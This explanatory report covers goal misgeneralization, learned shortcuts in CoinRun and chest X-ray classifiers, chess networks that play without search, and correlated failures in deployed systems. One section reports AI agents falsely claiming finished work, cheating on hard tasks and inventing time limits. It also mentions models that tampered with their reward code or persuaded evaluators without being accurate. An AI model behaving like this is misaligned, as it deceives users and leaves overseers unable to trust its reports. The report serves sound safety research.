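# Serious harm from simple learned rules in widely deployed AI systems

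## How a learned stand-in for the goal fails outside training

Machine learning is a way of building software without writing out its rules. Developers choose a model, usually a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and a training objective, a formula that scores the model's output. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers in small steps to improve the score on a set of examples or in a simulated world. Developers can check the score, but they usually can't tell from the numbers what rule the model has learned.

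A good training score doesn't show which rule a system has learned. If two features always occur together in the training data, a rule that follows one scores exactly as well as a rule that follows the other. A *learned proxy* is a feature or target that a system has learned to follow because it was correlated with the intended goal in training. The proxy does no damage while that correlation holds, but the correlation can fail under *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in which a system is used and those in which it was trained.

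A simple learned rule, with no planning behind it, can do serious harm if it is widely deployed, controls something important, or fails in many places at once. The more common worry is about a very capable system that plans towards the wrong goal. Both problems can begin when a system learns a stand-in for the intended goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. Two experiments, one on chest X-rays from 2018 and one on a video game from 2021, are clear examples.

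### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, a character starts at the left edge of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play the game by reinforcement learning. In this method, a system (the "agent") acts by trial and error, and the training algorithm strengthens behavior that led to reward. The agent got 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. They trained it for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

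Then the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still cleared the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was specified correctly, since the agent had only ever received it for getting the coin.

A character that keeps running right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so it takes some care to measure how completely the agent ignored it. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same training got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent could have done slightly better only because it was good at staying alive. When Shah, Varma and colleagues rebuilt the experiment at DeepMind for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and made the coin invisible, the agent's reward hardly changed.

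"Get to the end of the level" could still mean either moving right or reaching the wall, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and walked through it every time. The training method also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates peaked at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The two parts of the system had therefore learned different proxies for the coin, moving right for the agent and reaching the wall for the critic.

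When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to correct the behavior. But this fix requires knowing which coincidence to break, which is hard in settings richer than CoinRun. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a method that relies less on such foresight by training the agent on the situations where it falls furthest short of the best achievable score. In theory, this rules out the failure. In small grid worlds, it made agents more robust, although the available algorithms did not always find the solution that the theory predicts.

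It is hard to know in advance which proxy a system will learn. Langosco and colleagues expected proxies to be easier to learn than the real goal, either because they use simpler features or because they give more frequent feedback. That is plausible but does not predict much. In one of their mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek objects in mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. These agents tended to favour shape over colour, but their choices were orderly. After giving each object a single score per agent, Brown and Young could predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences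 from a first round of training also survived a second round with a different target. An agent can therefore behave quite regularly outside its training conditions, which makes its behaviour easy to mistake for success.

### The hospital in the X-ray

The X-ray case is older and closer to ordinary use. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained image classifiers to detect pneumonia, then compared how well the classifiers did on new images from the training hospitals and on images from elsewhere.

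A pneumonia classifier trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The reason is that pneumonia labels were much more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the X-rays carried one, than at NIH, where 1.2% did. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets an AUC of 0.861 on the mixed set. Much of the classifier's 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart, since it scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone.

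A neural network can easily tell which hospital an X-ray came from. The team trained a separate network to do this, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right helped give away the hospital. Removing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify an NIH X-ray.

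The study's most convincing evidence is a controlled experiment. Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of equal size, with half the cases from each hospital and pneumonia in 5% of cases overall. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
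| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of the label, the classifier's score rose on data from the two training hospitals and fell on data from Indiana. A developer with data from only the training hospitals would have picked the classifier that did worst in Indiana.

The classifier had learned something about disease as well as how to detect the hospital, so Shah and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they list it as a system that learned to detect the hospital rather than pneumonia. It scored 0.815 on the Indiana images, which all come from one source, so hospital identity could not have helped to sort them. The Indiana set held only 39 pneumonia cases, so every figure from it has a wide margin of error. The study used stored images, and no patient got a wrong diagnosis because of it.

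In a more recent study, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained the same type of network on NIH images and tested it at Stanford and in Hanoi. The ranking of patients mostly held up. The AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose in Hanoi, probably because the labels there were cleaner. But the cut-off above which the system raises a flag failed. With the cut-off that suited NIH, the network caught 42.4% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH and 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked Stanford's edema patients well above the others. Removing the hospital signal may not help. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that a model can carry less information about the hospital and still do no better at a new one.

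Newer systems that answer questions about images have their own shortcut, the wording of the questions. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the questions from a large chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. With only this proxy, it beat every leading image-reading model on unseen questions, and the average radiologist by more than ten percent.

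### Goal misgeneralization and its neighbours

CoinRun is the standard example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system trained with a correct objective stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than the intended goal. Shah and colleagues define this by the system's behaviour in the new setting. The system must have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to do the task. It must also fail to achieve that goal while doing some other task well. Their definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

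Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more mathematically. They compute the probability of an agent's path in two ways: averaged over many possible reward-seekers, each pursuing a different goal, and averaged over many possible "devices", which are fixed rules that map observations to actions. The path counts as goal misgeneralization if reward is low and the reward-seekers explain it better than the devices do. In a toy grid, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong square came from a reward-seeker, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds. It also compares explanations of the agent's behavior without examining the agent's internals.

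In a *capability failure*, a system in new conditions stops being competent at anything relevant. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a 3D world. When they turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

*Misspecification* means that the training objective itself was wrong, so the system learned what the objective rewarded instead of what its makers wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems were trained to win human evaluators' approval of their answers. They became better at convincing the evaluators that they were right, but their answers were no more accurate. Langosco and colleagues point out that the score on the training objective helps distinguish misspecification from the CoinRun agent's failure. A system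 with a misspecified objective scores well even as it behaves badly, whereas the CoinRun agent's score was also bad.

Goal misgeneralization can be hard to distinguish from misspecification in practice. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model, gave detailed advice on shoplifting although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless. Perhaps it had seen few harmful requests in training and had learned "be informative" as a proxy, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers, which would be misspecification. Shah and colleagues leave the case open. The two problems can also combine. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes models that earned reward for flattering users in training and then occasionally tampered with the code that computed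 their reward.

### Why competence is supposed to make it worse

Most researchers who write about goal misgeneralization consider it more dangerous than capability failure. Langosco and colleagues make the standard argument that a capable agent pursuing a wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent agent can only cause accidents.

The sphere-visiting agent is a small example of this failure. In training it often had a partner that knew the right order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed it just as skilfully and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its own losses. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The loss was large partly because the researchers had designed the new partner to be as misleading as possible,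 but a stuck agent could not have lost that much.

The phrase "arbitrarily bad" goes back to a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Suppose people value L different things, resources are limited, and a machine's objective includes only J of them. Once the easy gains are gone, the machine can raise those J things further only by taking resources from the rest. If it settles at all, everything omitted ends up at its minimum. Total utility may well rise at first. Whether it must eventually fall below any given level depends on two conditions. The first is, roughly, that people cannot lose one good without limit and stay tolerably well off through the others. The second is that the omitted goods can fall far enough. The theorem is about objectives that people write down, so applying it to learned goals is an extra step. It also assumes that the objective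 never changes and that the machine optimizes it to the limit.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) draw a sharper contrast with incompetence in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their dangerous agent knows its environment and picks the course of action that scores highest on a flawed objective. Under their conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. At the other extreme is behaviour that contains no information about the world. For example, an untrained network controlling a humanoid robot would safely but uselessly make it fall over and lie there.

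The CoinRun agent and the X-ray classifier sit at neither extreme. Each worked because it had learned a good deal about its surroundings. But the CoinRun experiments don't show that the agent compared where different routes would lead (what would count as showing this is a separate question), and a classifier that turns an image into a probability has no routes to compare. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), an early and influential statement of the worry, was about trained systems that run an optimization process of their own and might take extreme actions as a result. That leaves open how much damage a system can do if it follows its proxy competently but never weighs an outcome. The damage may be small, as with the agent stuck at the top of the map, or it may grow in some other way, for instance with the number of places where the same rule is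 running.

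## What it means to act without planning

A *shallow heuristic* is a learned rule that maps situations to actions without comparing the later consequences of alternative actions. *Planning* means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the outcomes of possible sequences of steps, not just the next step. Both definitions concern how a system chooses an action, regardless of how good the action is, how complicated the rule is, or whether an onlooker would say that the system has a goal. A shallow heuristic can take hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers to write down.

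### Where the optimization happens

A system that follows a shallow heuristic can still owe a great deal to optimization, which just means selecting for a high score. The selection can happen in three places:

- In training, the algorithm selects for a high training score. This is usually over before anyone uses the network.
- In a one-step choice, the running system gives each available action a score and takes the highest. In symbols, it picks the action *a* that maximizes Q(*s*, *a*), where *s* is the present situation and Q is a learned estimate of how good each action is.
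- In a search, the system uses a model of how the world changes to work out what could follow each action, and what could follow that, and then compares where the sequences end. A chess program might pick the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's strongest reply and its own best answer to that reply.

Search is planning, but training alone is not. A one-step choice of the action with the highest Q is harder to classify, because Q may estimate something far off, such as the chance of eventually winning. The system is planning if it gets that estimate by working through several possible continuations, even if the program around it only picks the highest number. It is following a shallow heuristic if it gets the estimate by matching the situation to a type that usually turned out well in training.

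A thermostat only compares the current temperature with a set one and switches the heating on or off. This keeps a room at 20 degrees through open windows and cold nights, so it is natural to say that the thermostat has a goal, though it does no planning. Nobody trained it, so its rule isn't a learned heuristic, but it is just as shallow as one. A heating controller that simulated the house under several schedules and picked the cheapest would be planning, although its goal would be much the same.

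Nearly all of a spam filter's optimization happens in training. When the filter runs, it estimates the probability that a message is spam and moves the message to the junk folder if the estimate is above a cut-off. The developers may have chosen the cut-off by weighing the harm of losing an invoice against the harm of letting through an unwanted advert. But the filter itself doesn't compare consequences when a message arrives, or predict how spammers will respond.

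### Grandmaster chess without search

Neither of those systems is very skilled, but shallow heuristics can produce skilled behavior. Chess is the best example, because it is perhaps the most famous planning problem in AI. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network at Google DeepMind to play chess with no explicit search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. At 50 milliseconds per move, this produced 15.3 billion estimates and would take about 8,864 days if run one after another.

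The researchers then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move alone. The largest had 270 million adjustable numbers. To play, the program gets the network's estimate for each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate, without looking further ahead.

The model reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each of which required the entire correct sequence of moves. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, solved 95.6% with search and 56.1% or 82.0% without it, depending on which of its two networks chose the moves. Memorization can't explain the result, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. The chess engine Stockfish had done the planning earlier, and training gave the model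 a rule that approximates Stockfish's results and is quick to apply.

The network's rating against other programs was only 2299, perhaps because people resign lost games and programs play on, or because its occasional tactical mistakes did more damage against programs. The network was also bad at finishing games that it had already won. Its training data gave every forced checkmate the same value, 100%, and it had no record of its own earlier moves. In one game, a smaller version of the network, with 9 million adjustable numbers, chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three, and nothing ensured that its next move would continue the same line. Some won games could therefore end in draws or even losses. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move whenever the network's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this. So the games included a little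 search, at the point where the player needed to commit to a sequence of moves.

Play without search has since improved. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a network design that plays better on its own and also strengthens the engine Leela Chess Zero when combined with search.

### Is there a search inside the network?

A program with no explicit search could still search implicitly. A transformer processes its input in a series of layers, and after training, later layers might work out the consequences of moves that earlier layers proposed. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of this in Leela. They switched off the engine's search and studied the network that proposes moves, using 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version did not.

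The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced the numbers for one square at one layer with those from a slightly altered position, and measured how much the probability of the correct move fell. In the middle layers, the square where the player's *following* move would land was unusually important. Replacing its numbers cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The average cut was 0.55 for the most sensitive of the squares that played no special part in the puzzle. A small classifier could also predict the following move from the internal numbers with 92% accuracy.

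The puzzles were chosen to need look-ahead, and the paper doesn't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. In a post about the paper, Jenner also separates look-ahead from search. The experiments showed that the network represents future moves along one good line, but not that it compares several lines. It might instead examine one promising line and fall back on a safe move if that line looks bad. Jenner also thought it unlikely that the network explicitly represents winning as an objective, which was part of the original worry about learned optimization.

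*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) proposes instead that the network may have learned patterns that span several moves, such as an exposed king with a knight and a rook in the right places. The internal numbers for a future square would then matter because the pattern includes that square. To test this, the author collected 1,895 composed puzzles with a single winning move. Leela's network got the first move right in slightly more than half. But it did better on deep checkmates than on shallow ones, whereas a player who calculates finds the deep ones harder. Finding a checkmate should also have sharply raised the network's estimated chance of winning, but that estimate stayed around 40% on the checkmates it solved and 30% on those it missed.

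Jenner replied that these puzzles were so hard that the network often got the first move right by luck, which is why his team had discarded any puzzle a weak network could solve. The two disagreed less than the titles of their work suggest, since Jenner also expected most of the network's numbers to store knowledge and patterns, and the sceptic accepted that some look-ahead might occasionally contribute.

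Later work has strengthened the case for look-ahead. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, though the signal at that distance was weak and depended heavily on the type of position. In puzzles with two good lines, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other, which is closer to search than anything in the original paper. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found that a newer Leela network processes candidate moves along largely parallel pathways. In the position they examined most closely, the network gave a pawn capture a higher probability (35.8%) than an immediate checkmate (28.8%). They traced this to the network putting too much weight on defensive considerations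 tied to a single pawn, which led it to favour a more cautious move.

Look-ahead inside a network doesn't always decide what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but not at the end. The signs of look-ahead were all present in these puzzles. In 97.0% of them, the part of the network that estimates the winner rated the position after the correct move more highly than the position after the chosen move. The late layers had overridden the correct move with a general preference for safe, quiet play, which is useful in most games. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers to counter that preference, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

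Leela probably relies mostly on stored patterns, with some look-ahead in sharp positions and some comparison of lines. None of these experiments was on the DeepMind network, which might work differently. But they do show that to find out whether a system plans, researchers have to interfere with its representation of the future and see whether its choice changes. Strong play is not enough evidence, and neither is behaviour that looks purposeful, like that of the CoinRun agent.

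### Agents that can plan but often misbehave without a plan

Planning is easier to recognize in language-model agents, in which a language model works in a loop, writing out its reasoning and using tools such as a command line. The model can list several approaches, predict where each would lead and pick one, which is planning by any definition. But these agents may still do harm through habits that aren't part of any plan.

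In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety research group Redwood Research, makes such a case, based mainly on his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that were hard to check, the models often stopped early and reported that they had finished. They played down problems, and on very hard tasks they often cheated without making this clear.

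Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed, and the model reported that it had deliberately kept the old code for "backward compatibility". When he asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said that it hadn't. In other cases, he let a model stop only after it said it had completed a checklist, and it sometimes said so when it hadn't. Models also cited time limits that didn't exist.

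Greenblatt calls the overall tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and doubts that a single goal lies behind it. He thinks much of it, perhaps most, comes from "a kludge of motivations" that did well in training, and from "subconscious" drives and heuristics more than from anything the model is actively aiming at. He suggests the cause is reinforcement learning on hard-to-grade tasks, where a model would often have earned more reward by skipping a difficult part without mentioning it than by trying and visibly failing. If he is right, the model has learned a habit such as "leave out the part that might fail" as a proxy for good work, and it could follow that habit without considering what a misled user would do next.

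This is one expert's experience, not a measurement. He was using the models in unusual ways and at the edge of their abilities, and he says he often can't tell a bad motive from a lack of skill. The behaviour also fits a simpler explanation, that the models try as hard as they can to do whatever training would have rewarded. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* lists several motives that could produce the same cheating, including reward-seeking, a patchwork of narrower motivations, and a hidden long-term scheme. It matters which is right because they would lead to different behaviour in other situations.

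A model that has motivations doesn't necessarily plan. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation as any pattern in a model that favours actions predicted to lead to some result, such as a closing bracket after an opening one in code. A model could have thousands of these patterns and no long-term goal.

In April 2026, Greenblatt expected that the specific problems he described would probably shrink a lot within a year, but that similar ones would persist on work that even experts struggle to judge. He also thinks stronger versions of these problems could eventually lead AI systems to seize control. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that unambitious motivations may become ambitious, because deployed models can influence one another through shared context and develop longer-term aims. Describing a system as a mixture of heuristics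 may therefore be accurate only at one stage.

### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure something related: whether models that fail do so in the same way each time. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has only bias, while one that picks a different option on each attempt has a lot of variance. The researchers define *error incoherence* as variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0, when all the error is bias, to 1, when it is all variance.

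The experiments covered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety-related attitudes.

The clearest result was that error incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions in every setting. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the *same* question or repair. The longer half had much higher error incoherence than the shorter half, at similar accuracy.

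Model size had a less consistent effect. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more systematic. On the hardest questions, scatter made up a constant or growing share of the error, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger versions reduced bias much faster than variance, which means they improved at heading for the right point sooner than at reaching it reliably.

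The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their summary, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down.

Critics have attacked both the definition and the inference. Error incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If total error falls from 40 to 8 and the variance part falls from 20 to 6, the model makes far fewer mistakes, but its error incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would score as perfectly coherent. A small model's bias may also come from lack of ability rather than a wrong goal, and a model that hides its aims could look harmless while anyone is measuring it. The same critics objected that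 in most of the experiments larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones. Hägele and colleagues have since reworded their summary to refer to incoherence in *errors* and to describe the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

The other critique is that longer attempts may produce more varied answers whichever model wrote them. A short argument may support only one or two of the options in a multiple-choice question, while a long one can make almost any option look plausible. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. The objection is weaker for the software repairs, which showed the same pattern without a list of options, although a longer series of edits also leaves more room to diverge.

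Simple rules usually fail consistently, which is a problem for the study because it treats bias as a sign of a misaligned goal. A spam filter that sends the same newsletter to the junk folder every day has an error incoherence of 0, and so does an X-ray classifier that always makes the same mistake about the same image, though neither is pursuing a goal. A low incoherence score therefore doesn't distinguish a planner with the wrong goal from a rule with no goal, and a high score isn't evidence of a simple rule.

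The tasks also had clear right answers, so the study left out most of what Greenblatt describes. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias may come to dominate as models improve if the training objective is wrong. Rewarding work that only looks finished would be an error of this kind.

The difference between bias and variance matters for prevention, regardless of what it implies about goals. When the researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. Bias did not change, because a mistake that a model makes every time remains in the average.

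## The argument from reach, access, coupling and correlation

If a system makes the same mistake whenever a certain situation arises, it makes that mistake for everyone in that situation. Before ChatGPT came out, people argued that this kind of repetition could cause serious harm, usually when discussing social media. In an interview with the World Economic Forum (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that algorithms were "having a massive effect on billions of people", and that hundreds of small nudges a day can move someone's opinions a long way. Davis (2021), in *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’*, reported a related concern that a machine could pose a serious risk without being more intelligent than people in everything.

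The full argument has five premises:

1. Learned rules are wrong in some of the conditions they meet in use.
2. *Reach*, the number of people, decisions or places that one system serves, multiplies the cases in which a rule is wrong.
3. *Access*, what a system can and may do in the world, sets how much harm each of those cases does.
4. Coupling and correlation turn separate errors into joint ones. In *coupling*, one system's output becomes another's input, so that they react to each other. In a *correlated failure*, many systems fail together because they share a cause.
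5. Correction comes too late to prevent serious harm.

The conclusion is that a system can do serious harm without planning. None of the premises requires it to have a goal or to predict the effects of its actions.

The premise about reach is mostly arithmetic, because if a rule fails in a fixed share of cases, ten times as many cases bring ten times as many failures. The premise about access is nearly true by definition, since a program that can only print a number can't steer a car, but how much access people grant is empirical. The claims about wrong rules, joint errors and late correction are entirely empirical. Each can be false of a particular system while the others are true. Pocket calculators have enormous reach and almost never give a wrong answer. A faulty film recommender may serve millions of people but do no more harm to each of them than a dull evening.

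The argument doesn't need all of its premises. Errors that stay separate can still add up to serious harm, though gradually. Wide reach isn't necessary if a single error is bad enough, as it could be in a power station. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly treats agency, resources, authority and coordination as possible contributors to a disaster, not as conditions for every disaster. It also requires anyone who claims that a single action could start a cascade to specify the action, how the failure would spread and which barriers would have to fail. The five premises don't supply those details, so they show what to look for in a system but don't establish that any particular system is dangerous.

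### Uses, errors and harm per error

The first three premises combine into a product:

expected harm = uses × error rate × harm per error

Suppose a chatbot answers a billion questions a day, and one answer in a million costs somebody $1,000. The expected loss is $1 million a day. A trading program that makes 1,000 trades a day and makes a $1 million mistake on one in 1,000 has the same expected loss. The chatbot's total is high because of its reach, and the trading program's because of its access.

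The factors can affect one another. Wider use often brings a system into conditions that its developers didn't prepare for, so the error rate rises along with the number of uses. Waymo's driverless cars, for example, have kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for as the company expands to 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Errors may also be concentrated in the cases where they do the most harm, so the average harm per error has to be calculated from the errors alone, not from all uses.

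Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the chatbot's fault. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer in *n* questions is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, or about 0.1% for a test of 1,000 questions. In a day of real use, the chatbot would give about 1,000 harmful answers. This difference in scale is realistic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of questions, while deployed language models process billions a day.

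### Why coupling is different from correlation

Suppose two navigation apps use the same map, which shows a bridge that no longer exists. Both apps send drivers to the river even though they exchange no information, so their errors are correlated. The apps are coupled if one sends its drivers down a side street and the other detects that traffic and sends its own drivers elsewhere, which changes the traffic the first app detects. Cutting the connection between the apps would remove the coupling but not the correlated errors, which need a different map to fix.

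*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes the same distinction for groups of language-model agents. Agents can influence one another towards the same answer as they interact, or they can share blind spots from the start because they run on the same model. A shared blind spot is easy to miss because agreement between the agents looks like confirmation. Buying models from several suppliers may not solve this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

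Coupling also makes it harder to judge a system by testing it alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of electricity grids, where the power line most likely to bring down the network is not necessarily the largest or most heavily loaded.

Both problems can occur together. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that this can happen in products built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) identifies dangers at three levels: dependence on a single model, several models failing together, and feedback loops inside large platforms.

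Engineers who study common cause failures use "coupling mechanism" for whatever exposes several components to the same cause, as Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) do in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*. In this report, that is a source of correlation.

### A thousand machines and a crew that can rescue thirty

Correlation has a precise effect on the number of failures. Take N systems that each fail with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two. When ρ is 0, one failure carries no information about another. When ρ is 1, either all the systems fail or none does. Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori (2008), in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, give formulas equivalent to these:

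mean number of failures = Np

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Each of the N systems contributes p(1 − p) to the variance by itself, plus ρp(1 − p) for each of the other N − 1 systems. A large group has far more pairings than systems, so even a weak correlation can add a lot to the variance. With 1,000 systems, a correlation of 0.001 roughly doubles it.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 machines, each with a 1% chance of getting stuck on a given day, and has a crew that can rescue 30 at once. Suppose also that all of a day's failures happen at the same time. The mean is 10 failures a day, whatever ρ is, but how often the crew can cope depends on how the failures are spread across days.

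| How the machines fail | ρ | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 30 failures | Average number left unattended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 0 | 3.1 | about 1 in 16 million | almost 0 |
| One day in 10, each has a 10% chance of failing; on other days none fails | 1/11 | 30 | 1 in 10 | 7.0 |
| One day in 1,090, all fail; on other days each has a 1-in-110 chance | 1/11 | 30 | 1 in 1,090 | 0.9 |
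| All together or not at all | 1 | 99.5 | 1 in 100 | 9.7 |

With ρ = 1, nothing goes wrong on 99 days out of 100. On the remaining day all 1,000 machines get stuck, the crew rescues 30, and 970 go unattended, so the average is 9.7 unattended machines a day. Correlation therefore makes very good days more common as well as very bad ones. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) describes the same pattern in loans, where correlation raises the chance of both unusually many and unusually few defaults.

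The two middle rows have the same p and ρ, yet one leaves about eight times as many machines unattended on average, and the other's worst day is far worse. So p and ρ don't determine the danger. In *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019) calculated how much the risk can still vary for a group of 100 borrowers, where each has a 1.7% chance of default and the correlation is 1/2. The smallest number of defaults that the lender has at least a 99% chance of not exceeding can be anything from 1 to 93, depending on the form of the dependence.

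Correlation raises the expected harm in this example because harm rises faster than the number of failures. The first 30 failures do no harm, and each one after that leaves a machine stranded. If each failure cost $100, the expected cost would be $1,000 a day for every value of ρ. If harm grew with the square of the number of failures, as it might when stranded machines obstruct one another, the expected harm would be 109.9 units a day at ρ = 0 and 10,000 at ρ = 1. Correlation can also reduce expected harm, as it would if a single failure were enough to close the whole service for the day. The service would then close almost every day if failures were independent, but only one day in 100 if they were perfectly correlated.

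Independence protects the company only because the crew can rescue 30 machines, well above the average of 10 that need it. A crew that could rescue only five would leave about five unattended on an ordinary day, even with no correlation.

### The San Francisco blackout

Something close to this example happened in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they go. This had worked during smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

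The cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the rule worked most of the time. Asking for help when unsure is a sensible rule for one car. It caused trouble because the blackout made many cars unsure at once and the capacity to answer them was limited. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

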